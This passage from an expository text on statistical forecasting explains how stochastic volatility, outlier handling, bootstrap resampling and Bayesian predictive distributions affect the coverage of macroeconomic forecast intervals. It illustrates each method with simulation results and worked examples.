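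For the autoregressions, the improvement in coverage lasted to longer horizons. Two years ahead, coverage was between 86% and 95% with constant variance and between 63% and 74% with stochastic volatility. The full distributions improved only at shorter horizons. Stochastic volatility lowered the log score for all four variables together, where lower is better, from 9.23 to 7.60 one quarter ahead, but two years ahead the scores were almost the same (15.41 against 15.42). Stochastic volatility also did not remove all the runs of errors in one direction. Growth forecasts were too high for an extended period in the early 1990s with either type of variance, and errors for the funds rate remained strongly correlated from quarter to quarter.

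The test period began just after volatility had fallen and ended one quarter before the worst of the financial crisis. The results therefore mostly show that the model can narrow intervals that are too wide, and they provide much less evidence about whether it can widen them in time.

### The same test in a structural model

Central banks also forecast with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of the economy from the decisions of households, firms and the central bank. Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016), in *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, tested a small DSGE model on 78 vintages of US data from January 1992 to April 2011, a period that includes the crisis. They compared constant shock variances with several alternatives, including a single break at the end of 1984 and log variances that follow a random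 walk.

The table gives the coverage of 70% intervals one quarter ahead, with the average total width in percentage points in brackets. Growth is at a quarterly rate, and inflation and the funds rate are at annual rates.

| Shock variances | Output growth | Inflation | Funds rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 89% (1.96) | 87% (2.93) | 86% (2.20) |
| One break, end of 1984 | 76% (1.17) | 74% (1.96) | 62% (1.20) |
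| Random walk | 76% (1.35) | 76% (2.30) | 73% (1.32) |

The random-walk intervals were 21% to 40% narrower than the constant-variance ones, and their coverage was closer to nominal. The model with a single break did almost as well for growth and inflation, which suggests that most of the gain came from recognizing the Great Moderation. But the researchers chose the date of that break with hindsight.

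Two years ahead, the intervals for the funds rate contained the actual rate only 49% of the time with random-walk variances and 54% with constant ones. The funds-rate intervals also failed Christoffersen's independence test in every version, so their misses came in clusters. Diebold and colleagues expected this, because small DSGE models don't capture how persistent the funds rate is, and a better model of the variance can't correct a forecast whose center is persistently wrong.

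The full distributions are less favourable to the random-walk version at long horizons. For the three variables together, its log score was slightly better than the constant-variance version's one quarter ahead (6.22 against 6.41, where lower is better) but much worse at eight quarters (12.87 against 7.06). The log score heavily penalizes a narrow distribution when the outcome falls where it assigned almost no probability, and a wide distribution avoids that penalty.

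### The pandemic quarters

In 2020 output collapsed and then rebounded within a few months, by amounts far outside the range of earlier postwar data. Such observations distort the estimates of a model fitted to them. Suppose that among the industry's 40 quarters, growth was 10 points below its mean in one quarter, 10 points above it in the next, and then back to normal. Least squares would estimate $\phi$ at about −0.36 instead of 0.5, because the largest movement in the sample was a complete reversal. The residual standard deviation would rise from 0.80 to 2.24. The forecast for next quarter would change from 0.90 ± 1.57 to 0.21 ± 4.39, and if shocks had returned to their usual size, the new interval would contain nearly every outcome.

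Ordinary stochastic volatility is only a partial answer. When volatility follows a random walk, it has no normal level to return to, so one extreme quarter raises the model's estimate of volatility and the intervals stay wide until enough calm quarters have passed. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second, temporary source of volatility. Each shock has an extra scale factor, which equals 1 in most quarters and occasionally takes a value between 2 and 20 (European Central Bank slides, 2021). The model estimates the small probability of these larger values for each variable. The factor is drawn independently each quarter, so the model can attribute the spring of 2020 to an outlier without raising its estimate of underlying volatility.

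This widens the interval much less than it raises the standard deviation of the shocks. If the probability of an outlier is 1% a quarter, the standard deviation is 57% larger than without outliers, and a normal interval based on it would be 57% wider. The correct 95% interval is only 4% wider, because nearly all the extra variance comes from rare quarters far outside it. The correct 99% interval is 16% wider.

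Forecasters who know which quarters were abnormal can also treat them as missing data. In the example, this restores the interval to about ±1.57, but it implies that nothing similar can happen again. Carriero and colleagues criticize an approach for this reason in a 2021 draft, noting that ignoring uncertainty about when outliers occur produces strikingly tight distributions.

Later work mostly combines drifting volatility with an allowance for outliers. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) argues that drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility may not be enough to handle the COVID-19 outliers, and adds fat-tailed errors, with the tail thickness estimated from the data. Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables*, use the scale factors from the 2024 paper in a model of 25 US series, and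 let log volatility return to an average level instead of drifting freely.

*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares 19 VARs of ten monetary and fiscal variables on forecasts made from the fourth quarter of 2020 onwards. Models with t-distributed errors beat those with normal errors at both horizons and on both measures of accuracy. This is good evidence that fat tails help a model recover from outliers in its sample, but not that they would have helped before the pandemic, because every forecast came after the initial collapse.

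### When the coefficients drift too

Coefficients can drift as well as volatility, and the long-run averages to which forecasts return can drift with them. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) tested VARs in which every coefficient and variance follows its own random walk. The VARs forecast US output growth, inflation, the funds rate and a credit spread (the gap between corporate and government bond rates) from 1980 to mid-2013. The table shows the coverage of nominal 68% intervals.

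| Series | Two lags, one quarter | Two lags, two years | Five lags, one quarter | Five lags, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 68% | 82% | 78% | 99% |
| Inflation | 78% | 83% | 82% | 98% |
| Funds rate | 69% | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Credit spread | 67% | 69% | 72% | 92% |

With two lags, the intervals are about right for the funds rate and the credit spread, and too wide for growth and inflation two years ahead. With five lags, they are too wide almost everywhere. The two-year interval for growth averaged 5.54 points wide with five lags, compared with 1.65 with two. This is probably because the model has 46 drifting quantities with two lags and 94 with five, and uncertainty about how each might drift over the next two years widens the forecast interval. These models can therefore overcorrect for intervals that are too narrow.

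Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a few common forces drive all the drift in the coefficients, so they tie them to a few shared factors. In the five-lag model, this made the two-year-ahead interval for growth a quarter narrower, though it still covered 96% of outcomes. They also report that misses for the funds rate are clustered, but their formal tests are hard to reconcile with their coverage figures. One test strongly rejects correct coverage for output growth, even though the hit rate is exactly 68%.

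### Why the models react late

In all these random-walk models, the best guess for next quarter's volatility is close to this quarter's. The volatility estimate rises only after large shocks occur, and one quarter is weak evidence that shocks have become larger. With $\omega$ at 0.2, the estimated variance moves roughly an eighth of the way towards each new squared shock. The table shows approximate coverage rates for nominal 95% intervals one quarter ahead, after the standard deviation of the shocks suddenly doubles. It compares this updating rule with a constant variance fitted to the latest 40 quarters.

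| Turbulent quarters already seen | Drifting variance | Constant variance, 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% |
| 4 | 86% | 74% |
| 8 | 91% | 79% |

Models with drifting variance recover much faster after a break, but they give no protection in the quarter when it happens. Diebold and colleagues found this pattern when output fell sharply in the fourth quarter of 2008. Their constant-variance model did better than the others because its estimates still included the large shocks from before 1984. The stochastic-volatility models adapted with a lag, and the model with a single break in 1984 did not adapt at all.

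More elaborate models can also adjust late. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) adds common volatility factors to VARs of 20 US series and compares them with a standard stochastic-volatility VAR. When the 2008 crisis began, most of the new versions forecast worse than the standard one and overtook it for most of the main series only after a few quarters.

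A forecaster could widen the interval in advance to allow for a possible break. If there is a 10% chance that the shocks will double next quarter, the correct 95% interval is 14% wider than usual. This interval covers 95% of outcomes on average over quarters with and without a break, but only 73% in a quarter when the shocks do double.

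## Bootstrap forecast intervals

Each correction described so far needs its own formula, and many of the formulas assume normal shocks. A bootstrap replaces the formulas with simulation. The forecaster uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories, re-estimates the model on each one, and forecasts with every set of estimates. The spread of the simulated outcomes reflects both error in the coefficients and future shocks, and the shape of their distribution comes from the residuals rather than an assumed normal curve.

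The bootstrap places forecast intervals much better when the shocks are skewed. If the shocks are normal and the sample is short, the basic version covers no more outcomes than the plug-in interval. The bootstrap also offers little protection against a wrong model, because it generates every artificial history from the model the forecaster chose.

### The algorithm

*Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes* (Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, 2004) gives a procedure that works for autoregressions and for models with moving-average terms. The steps for an AR(1) are as follows.

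1. Fit the model by least squares and keep the residuals.
2. Subtract the average residual from each one, and scale them all up slightly.
3. Build an artificial history from the fitted coefficients, adding a residual drawn at random, with replacement, in each quarter:
$$y^*_t=\hat a+\hat\phi\,y^*_{t-1}+\varepsilon^*_t .$$
4. Re-estimate the model on the artificial history, which gives new coefficients $\hat a^*$ and $\hat\phi^*$.
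5. Forecast from the actual latest observation, using the new coefficients and a freshly drawn residual:
$$y^*_{n+1}=\hat a^*+\hat\phi^*y_n+\varepsilon^*_{n+1}.$$
For later quarters, apply the equation again to each simulated value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times.
7. Sort the simulated values for the quarter of interest. Their 2.5% and 97.5% points are the limits of the 95% interval.

In the running example, one artificial history might give a mean of 0.40 and a coefficient of 0.41. Starting from the actual value of 1.3, the forecast is 0.40 + 0.41 × (1.3 − 0.40) = 0.77. Adding a drawn residual of −1.10 gives a simulated outcome of −0.33. Another history might give a mean of 0.65 and a coefficient of 0.56, which makes the forecast 1.01, and adding a residual of 0.45 gives an outcome of 1.46.

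Step 4 adds uncertainty about the coefficients. Step 5 adds uncertainty about future shocks. It draws the shocks from the residuals, so if the residuals have a long tail on one side, the interval extends further on that side. Step 5 also uses the actual latest figure, so the interval is wider when the forecast starts from a deep recession, because differences in $\hat\phi^*$ then change the forecast more.

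Step 2 deals with residuals that are too small. With $T$ observations and $p$ lags, the scaling factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T-p}{T-2p}} .$$

For an AR(1) with 40 residuals, the rescaling factor is $\sqrt{40/39}$, which raises the residual standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.81. The full degrees-of-freedom correction gave 0.82 because it counts the intercept as well as the lag coefficient, while the rescaling factor counts only the lag coefficient.

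Running the simulation only 1,000 times adds a little error. About 25 simulated values lie beyond each limit of a 95% interval, so the true probability in each nominal 2.5% tail has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Using 5,000 repetitions cuts the standard error to about 0.2 percentage points.

Pascual and colleagues prove that the simulated distribution converges to the true one as the sample grows if the model has the right form and the shocks have a finite fourth moment, which rules out very fat tails.

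### Two other ways to resample

The conditional bootstrap, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 1997, skips steps 3 and 4. It keeps the original coefficients and draws only future shocks. It is very fast and handles lopsided shocks, but like the plug-in interval, it leaves out coefficient error.

Thombs and Schucany's 1990 backward method re-estimates the autoregression on each artificial history. Every history ends with the actual latest figures, because the forecast depends on them. To generate these histories, the method runs the autoregression in reverse, writing each quarter as a function of the quarters that follow it plus an error, so the forecaster can start from the latest figures and simulate back to the beginning of the sample.

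If the shocks are not normal, the backward method is not strictly right, because it draws the reversed model's errors one at a time as if they were independent, when they are only uncorrelated. It is also hard to apply to some models, including those with moving-average terms, because they have no convenient reverse form. Pascual and colleagues avoid both problems by using the actual latest figures only in step 5.

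The backward and full bootstraps perform about equally well where both apply. Pascual and colleagues simulated a persistent AR(2) with normal shocks and built 80% intervals for three steps ahead. With 25 observations, coverage was 70.0% for the plug-in interval, 70.1% for the backward bootstrap and 73.3% for the full bootstrap. With 100 observations, it was 78.0%, 77.6% and 78.3%, respectively. Both bootstraps fall well short of 80% in the smaller sample because they start from least-squares estimates that understate the persistence.

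### Normal, fat-tailed and lopsided shocks

Three years earlier, in *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities*, Pascual, Romo and Ruiz tried to separate the effect of coefficient error from the effect of non-normal shocks. They simulated 1,000 series from an ARMA(1,1), a model with one lag of the series and one lag of the shock, and compared the plug-in interval, the conditional bootstrap and the full bootstrap on each series. Their full bootstrap centred the residuals but did not rescale them. The table shows coverage one step ahead. The Student-t shocks have three degrees of freedom, and the exponential shocks have a long upper tail.

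| Shocks | Nominal coverage | Observations | Plug-in | Conditional bootstrap | Full bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 25 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Normal | 95% | 100 | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Exponential | 95% | 25 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Exponential | 95% | 100 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Student-t | 80% | 25 | 82.0% | 74.1% | 78.8% |
| Student-t | 80% | 100 | 86.1% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

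When shocks follow a Student-t distribution, the plug-in interval is too wide at the 80% level, and a longer sample makes this worse. With 100 observations, the plug-in interval had an average width of 2.47 and the full bootstrap interval 1.94, while the correct width was 1.90. At the 95% level, the full bootstrap covered 93.0% of outcomes with 25 observations and 94.3% with 100, even though the later proof does not apply to these shocks because their fourth moment is infinite.

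In the exponential rows, the plug-in interval has nearly the right overall coverage, but all its misses are on one side. With 100 observations, 5.6% of outcomes fell above the interval and none below it, compared with 3.1% above and 2.0% below for the full bootstrap.

If the shocks in the running example followed this exponential distribution, no shock could be worse than −0.8, and the correct 95% interval would run from 0.12 to 3.05. The plug-in interval runs from −0.67 to 2.47. A firm using it would prepare for a fall in output that could not happen, and would face a 5% chance of growth above the upper limit instead of the intended 2.5%.

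A bootstrap forecast interval should also take its endpoints directly from the quantiles of the simulated values. A common formula for confidence intervals, the percentile method described by the statistician Peter Hall, instead subtracts those quantiles from twice the point forecast. For a forecast interval, this flips the distribution, so a long upper tail becomes a long lower one. With exponential shocks and 100 observations, this method cut the full bootstrap's coverage from 94.9% to 87.4%, and every outcome outside the interval was above it.

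One comparison in the 2004 paper should be set aside because the plug-in calculation probably contains a mistake. For a series differenced twice, with 100 observations and normal shocks, Pascual and colleagues report that the 95% plug-in interval three steps ahead covered 99.2% of outcomes. Its average width was 27.7, but the correct width is 19.7. Estimation error could not produce such a large gap with 100 observations.

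### Why the gain is small when shocks are normal

In the first row of the table, the full bootstrap and the plug-in interval have the same coverage, even though only the bootstrap allows for coefficient error. Re-estimating the coefficients raises the bootstrap's coverage, but estimating the shape of the tails from very few residuals lowers it by the same amount.

With 25 observations, the ARMA(1,1) leaves 24 residuals, each equally likely to be drawn. Their 2.5% and 97.5% points are the smallest and largest residuals, which set the ends of the conditional bootstrap interval. If the residuals were the true shocks, a new shock would fall between the smallest and largest with probability 23/25, or 92%. The same reasoning gives 92% with 50 observations and 94% with 100.

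The conditional bootstrap actually covered 90.7%, 92.1% and 93.7% at the three sample sizes. The limited number of residuals therefore explains most of its shortfall. The rest probably comes from error in the estimated coefficients and from residuals that are smaller than the shocks.

The plug-in interval takes its tails from the normal distribution, which was the correct one in this simulation. Its average width with 25 observations was 3.90, almost the same as the correct 3.92, which suggests that Pascual and colleagues had already divided the sum of squared residuals by the degrees of freedom. Re-estimating the coefficients added two points to the conditional bootstrap's coverage, just enough to match the plug-in interval's.

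A forecaster with a long series and nearly normal shocks gains little from resampling. Pascual and colleagues applied their method to 165 months of Italian industrial production, after removing outliers. The residuals were close to normal, and the bootstrap and plug-in intervals almost coincided over the next two years.

### Correcting the bias

Least squares tends to underestimate persistence, and the full bootstrap makes this worse. It simulates artificial histories using a fitted coefficient that is too low on average, and re-estimating the coefficient on those histories lowers it again.

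In the earlier example with a true $\phi$ of 0.9 and 40 quarters, the fitted coefficient averaged 0.81. Artificial histories generated with 0.81 give re-estimated coefficients that average about 0.72. With a coefficient of 0.72, the forecast standard deviation eight quarters ahead is 30% too small, compared with 19% for the plug-in interval. Variation in $\hat\phi^*$ across histories widens the bootstrap interval and offsets part of this shortfall, but the interval is still too narrow.

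The forecaster can use the same simulation to measure the bias and remove it. The re-estimated coefficients are lower than the coefficient that generated the histories by 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09, so the forecaster adds 0.09 to the original estimate and gets 0.90. The forecaster then uses the corrected coefficient to generate a new set of histories, and corrects the coefficient re-estimated from each one in the same way.

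Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, use the bootstrap both to allow for coefficient error and to reduce this bias. They also consider a separate correction for forecasts several steps ahead. Such forecasts depend on powers of the coefficient, and even when the estimate is right on average, its higher powers are not. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, its fourth power averages 0.078, while the true fourth power is 0.0625.

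For series close to a random walk, Clements and Kim compare the bootstrap correction with two estimators. The Andrews–Chen estimator is designed to be too high as often as it is too low, and the Roy–Fuller estimator adjusts the least-squares estimate based on a statistical test of how close the series is to a random walk. Roy–Fuller generally gave the best intervals of the three.

Bias correction can push the estimated coefficient above 1 in many of a bootstrap's artificial histories, which makes their forecasts explosive. When the histories have 40 observations and are generated from a coefficient of 0.9, a normal approximation suggests that Kendall's formula gives an explosive forecast in roughly one history in ten.

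If one simulation in ten explodes, those simulations can set the 95% limits at long horizons, because the limits cut off only 2.5% in each tail. A few explosive simulations would not matter, because the limits are quantiles and do not depend on how extreme the most extreme values are. Capping each corrected coefficient just below 1 keeps the simulations from exploding.

### Predictive residuals and simulated forecast errors

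Pan and Politis published two other refinements in 2016. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Nonlinear Autoregressive Models* (Wu and Politis, 2024) extends both to models in which the forecast is a nonlinear function of past values.

A bootstrap can resample predictive residuals instead of ordinary ones. To compute them, the forecaster refits the model without each quarter in turn and records the refitted model's error for that quarter. For an AR(1) with 40 observations, this raises the standard deviation of the residuals by about 5%, from 0.80 to about 0.84. That is slightly more than the estimated standard deviation of the shocks, 0.82, because each predictive residual also includes some coefficient error. In a short sample, the excess partly makes up for the lack of extreme shocks.

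In a large model, predictive residuals are much larger than the true shocks. In the four-variable VAR with 17 coefficients per equation and 40 observations, they are at least 32% larger, while ordinary residuals are about 24% smaller. For such a model, it would be better to use ordinary residuals multiplied by $\sqrt{40/23}$.

The other refinement is to simulate forecast errors instead of future values. In each repetition, the forecaster generates a future value with the original coefficients and forecasts it with the re-estimated ones. The future value minus its forecast is a simulated forecast error. The ends of the interval are the actual point forecast plus the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these errors. Wu and Politis show that the simulated errors reproduce both parts of the real forecast error, the future shock and the coefficient error.

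Simulating forecast errors also handles the bias better than simulating future values directly. An interval built from simulated future values is centred on forecasts made with $\hat\phi^*$, which contains the bias twice. Using simulated errors shifts the centre the other way. In the running example, the average $\hat\phi^*$ is about 0.44, so the interval from simulated values is centred as if the coefficient were 0.44. The interval from simulated errors is centred as if it were 0.56, close to the 0.57 given by Kendall's correction.

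Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025), in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, test these methods alongside two of their own. In each repetition, their methods give every quarter a random weight, averaging 1, and re-estimate the model, instead of building an artificial history. The methods minimize the sum of absolute errors rather than squared errors, which makes the estimates less sensitive to outliers. One method simulates future values, and the other simulates forecast errors with predictive residuals.

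The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals in 500 simulated AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.6$ and normal shocks. The correct interval three steps ahead is 4.78 wide.

| Method | 25 observations, one step | 25 observations, three steps | 50 observations, three steps | Average width, 25 observations, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 91.3% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 4.35 |
| Conditional bootstrap | 90.9% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 4.39 |
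| Backward bootstrap | 91.9% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.51 |
| Full bootstrap | 91.9% | 90.1% | 92.5% | 4.57 |
| Pan and Politis | 93.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 5.03 |
| Random weights, future values | 93.2% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 5.52 |
| Random weights, forecast errors | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 5.63 |

The plug-in interval's coverage falls six points short when forecasting three steps ahead from 25 observations. The full bootstrap recovers about one of those points, Pan and Politis's method three, and the random-weight methods more than four. They do this by widening the interval. The last interval in the table is 18% wider than one from a forecaster who knew the model exactly, because the model has to be estimated from 25 observations. The random-weight methods are also faster, taking 1.2 seconds per series against 4.1 for the full bootstrap with 500 observations and simulated future values.

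### Lag selection, blocks and several series

The algorithm takes the number of lags as known. *On sieve bootstrap prediction intervals* (Alonso, Peña and Romo, 2003) instead approximates the series with an autoregression whose number of lags increases with the sample size. This "sieve" bootstrap works for any series that an autoregression with enough lags can describe, so the forecaster does not have to choose moving-average terms. Alonso and colleagues choose the number of lags once, with a version of the AIC adjusted for small samples, and keep it for every artificial history.

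The forecaster can instead choose the lags again for each history, so that some simulated futures come from a model with one lag and others from a model with three. This approach raised coverage in Lu and Wang's small simulation. It allows for the chance that the selection method would have picked different lags in another sample. But the histories still come from the model selected first, so the approach gives little information about what would happen if that model were badly wrong.

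Drawing residuals one at a time also assumes that the shocks are independent. If large shocks come in clusters, single draws scatter them across the simulated history. A block bootstrap keeps the clusters together by drawing runs of consecutive residuals, but a short sample has few runs to draw from. Forty quarterly residuals contain ten separate blocks of four quarters, or 37 if the blocks may overlap. Longer blocks preserve more of the clustering, but there are fewer of them. Blocks are also drawn without regard to whether the economy is calm or turbulent at the forecast origin, so the interval has an average width in both cases.

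For a VAR, the forecaster draws all the residuals for one quarter together. If output and employment both fell unexpectedly in the same quarter, the simulated futures can include that combination. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, but when each equation has 17 coefficients, the estimates from the artificial histories can easily be explosive.

### Resampling from the wrong model

The bootstrap measures how much the estimates would vary if the fitted model were true. Suppose that growth in the running example is really a random walk, but the forecaster has fitted an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5. The fitted AR(1) generates the artificial histories, so each one returns quickly to its mean. Re-estimating on those histories gives coefficients scattered around 0.5, and the year-ahead half-width stays near 2, when it should be 3.62 for a random walk.

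Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, measured how a wrong model affects resampling for count data, such as the number of active drilling rigs each week. In their basic model, each unit counted this week remains in next week's count with a fixed probability, and a random number of new units arrives. They simulated series in which the arrivals varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, fitted a model that assumed Poisson arrivals, and used it to estimate the probability that the next count would be 1 or 2.

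They then built 95% confidence intervals for this probability with two bootstraps. One generated artificial histories from the fitted Poisson model. The other generated them from the observed frequencies, such as how often a 3 had followed a 2, and refitted the Poisson model to them. The intervals were meant to cover the probability that the Poisson model would give with unlimited data.

| Observations | Histories from the fitted model | Histories from observed frequencies |
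|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 500 | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| 5,000 | 91.4% | 93.2% |

When the Poisson model was right, the two bootstraps had nearly the same coverage and width, so using the observed frequencies had almost no disadvantage. When the model was wrong, the histories from the fitted model understated how much the estimates vary. The difference was only two to four points because neither interval has to contain the true probability, which would be a harder target.

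Faymonville and colleagues tested that separately, using intervals from large-sample formulas. The Poisson model's interval contained the true probability in 72% of simulations with 100 observations but only 29% with 5,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. An interval based only on the observed frequencies contained it in 89% and 94% of simulations, respectively, but was about four times as wide.

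Forecast intervals always account for the next shock, whose size does not shrink with more data, so they do not collapse like this. But their coverage can move away from the nominal level as the sample grows, as it did in the experiments with quantile autoregression.

### Breaks, outliers and growth curves

The bootstrap treats all past shocks as equally likely to recur. If shocks doubled in size two years ago, only eight of 40 quarterly residuals reflect the new conditions, and about 80% of the draws come from the period when shocks were typically half as large. Resampling also cannot produce a shock larger than the largest residual, so the intervals don't allow for one.

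An outlier creates the opposite problem. Suppose one of the 40 residuals is −10 points, from a pandemic or a strike, and the model fits well otherwise. The bootstrap draws it with probability 1/40, exactly 2.5%, so the lower limit one quarter ahead depends on whether slightly more or fewer than 25 of the 1,000 simulations include it. Four quarters ahead, about 5% of simulations have the outlier in one of the last two quarters, so the lower limit is at least four points below the forecast. The forecaster should choose and state a probability for such a quarter.

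Bootstrap intervals also perform poorly for growth curves, the S-shaped curves that forecasters fit to the spread of a new product. Chatfield reports that Meade and Islam found these intervals far too narrow. The forecasts depend on the level at which sales will stop growing, but data from the early part of the curve contain little information about that level, and the artificial histories all follow the one fitted curve.

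### Quantile autoregression

In an ordinary autoregression, the coefficient is the same whether the quarter turns out well or badly. This may not be true of economic series. Unemployment tends to jump in recessions and fall slowly afterwards, and earlier research by Koenker and Xiao found that increases in US gasoline prices persisted while decreases tended to reverse. A quantile autoregression lets the coefficients depend on how good the quarter is:

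$$y_t=\phi_0(U_t)+\phi_1(U_t)\,y_{t-1}.$$

Here $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that gives the quarter's rank, from worst to best. In one of the models that Novo and Sánchez-Sellero simulate, $\phi_1$ rises from 0.25 in the worst quarters to 1 in the best 12%, when the series behaves like a random walk. The uncertainty about next quarter then depends on the latest figure, because that figure is multiplied by the unknown coefficient. An ordinary autoregression gives intervals of nearly the same width every time.

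To build an interval, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero draw a rank for each future quarter, estimate the coefficients for that rank on randomly weighted data, and calculate the next value. They repeat this 5,000 times and take quantiles of the results. Another version of their method simulates forecast errors. Xiao's 2012 method follows the same steps without the random weights, so it doesn't account for error in the estimated coefficients.

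In the simulation with changing coefficients, all eight methods based on ordinary autoregressions fell short of their nominal 90% coverage, and they did worse with 1,000 observations than with 100. The quantile methods improved as the sample grew, but they need more data. When an ordinary AR(1) was the true model and the sample had 25 observations, the forecast-error version of the quantile method covered 90.4% of outcomes at a nominal 95%, compared with 93.6% for the equivalent method based on an ordinary autoregression.

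Novo and Sánchez-Sellero then forecast weekly US gasoline prices up to early 2004, each time fitting a model with four lags to the previous 600 weeks. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the actual price across 96 forecasts.

| Method | Coverage | Average width, dollars a gallon |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 79.2% | 0.06 |
| Full bootstrap | 83.3% | 0.07 |
| Pan and Politis | 87.5% | 0.07 |
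| Quantile autoregression, no coefficient error | 96.9% | 0.09 |
| Quantile autoregression, forecast errors | 96.9% | 0.10 |

With 600 observations, coefficient error is small, and Xiao's method, which ignores it, did as well as the method that allows for it. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing the model.

The results were different for US unemployment. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero used half-yearly figures from 1948 to 2025 and fitted models with two lags to the previous 50 observations, about as many as economic forecasters often have. Two years ahead, the nominal 95% intervals from the plug-in method and the full bootstrap each covered 82% of outcomes. The quantile method with forecast errors covered 89%. The ordinary autoregression with random weights covered 92%, and its intervals were 47% wider than the plug-in ones.

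## Bayesian forecast distributions

A Bayesian forecast keeps the data fixed and varies the model's parameters, whereas a bootstrap generates new data from the fitted model. The forecaster produces a forecast distribution for each set of parameter values and combines these distributions, weighting each by how probable its parameter values are given the data. This widens the interval to reflect uncertainty about the parameters, without a separate correction.

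The weights depend partly on the prior, the probabilities the forecaster assigns to parameter values before seeing the data. With 40 quarters of data and a large model, the prior can influence the interval more than the data does.

### Averaging over the parameters

Let $\theta$ stand for all the unknown parameters, which in the AR(1) are the mean, the carry-over coefficient $\phi$ and the size of the shocks. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data under each value of $\theta$. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, $p(\theta\mid\text{data})$. The predictive distribution averages the model's forecasts over it:

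$$p(y_{\text{future}}\mid\text{data})=\int p(y_{\text{future}}\mid\theta,\text{data})\;p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta .$$

As Karlsson (2012) points out in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, the first factor represents the uncertainty about future shocks and the second represents the uncertainty about the parameters. A plug-in forecast puts all the weight on one value of $\theta$.

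The variance of the predictive distribution splits in the same way:

$$\text{Var}(y\mid\text{data})=E\big[\text{Var}(y\mid\theta,\text{data})\big]+\text{Var}\big(E[y\mid\theta,\text{data}]\big).$$

The first term is the shock variance, averaged over the posterior. The second is the variance of the point forecast as the parameters change.

In the running example, suppose the forecaster uses the usual flat prior, which favours no value of the coefficients and weights each shock variance $\sigma^2$ in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. The average shock variance is then 25.6/36 = 0.71, and the point forecast has a variance of 0.03, so shocks account for 96% of the total forecast variance. The average shock variance is above the plug-in figure of 0.64 partly because 40 quarters of data are too few to rule out much larger shocks.

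One quarter ahead, the predictive distribution is a Student t with $T-k=38$ degrees of freedom. Its centre is the least-squares forecast, 0.9, and its scale is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25.6}{38}\,(1+0.044)}=0.84 .$$

Multiplying by 2.02 gives a 95% half-width of 1.70, exactly the figure that the classical corrections produced.

The Bayesian and classical intervals match slightly less closely for a VAR. With four variables, 17 coefficients per equation and 40 observations, the classical interval uses 23 degrees of freedom. Under the standard flat prior for a whole VAR, the t distribution for one variable has only 20 degrees of freedom, because the forecaster also has to estimate how the four shocks move together. The Bayesian interval is about 8% wider than the classical one and 80% wider than the plug-in interval. Coefficient error makes up 30% of the forecast variance from a typical starting point.

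Posterior predictive variance can be split into terms in more than one way. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, show that the model and the data fix the total, while the terms depend on which unknowns the forecaster conditions on. They suggest comparing each term's share of the total to see what determines an interval's width and which layers of a model contribute too little to keep.

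### Simulating longer horizons

Two or more quarters ahead, the forecast contains products of uncertain coefficients, and the predictive distribution generally has no formula, so the forecaster simulates it. For the AR(1) with a flat prior, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw a shock variance by dividing 25.6 by a random number from a chi-squared distribution with 38 degrees of freedom.
2. Draw $\phi$ from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{34.1}$. Draw the height of the regression line, measured where last quarter's growth was 0.5%, from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{40}$.
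3. Draw a shock for each future quarter and apply the equation one quarter at a time, starting from the actual latest figure.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated values for the quarter of interest.

In one repetition, the draws might be a $\sigma$ of 0.78, a $\phi$ of 0.58 and a height of 0.56. The forecast for next quarter is then 0.56 + 0.58 × 0.8 = 1.02, and a shock of −0.50 lowers it to 0.52. Starting from 0.52, the forecast for the following quarter is 0.57, and a shock of 0.90 raises it to 1.47.

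Four quarters ahead, this recipe gives a forecast of about 0.58 with a half-width of about 2.05. The plug-in half-width was 1.81, and the classical corrections raised it to 1.98. The Bayesian interval is a little wider because raising $\phi$ above 0.5 increases the forecast variance more than lowering it by the same amount reduces the variance. When a model has more unknowns, each repetition must also draw those, such as future variances when volatility drifts or the true latest figures when agencies revise the data.

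The flat prior allows explosive values of $\phi$ above 1. These are rare in the running example, where 1 is more than three standard deviations away, but they can dominate the long-horizon intervals of a persistent series. Many forecasters discard such draws, which is equivalent to using a prior that rules them out.

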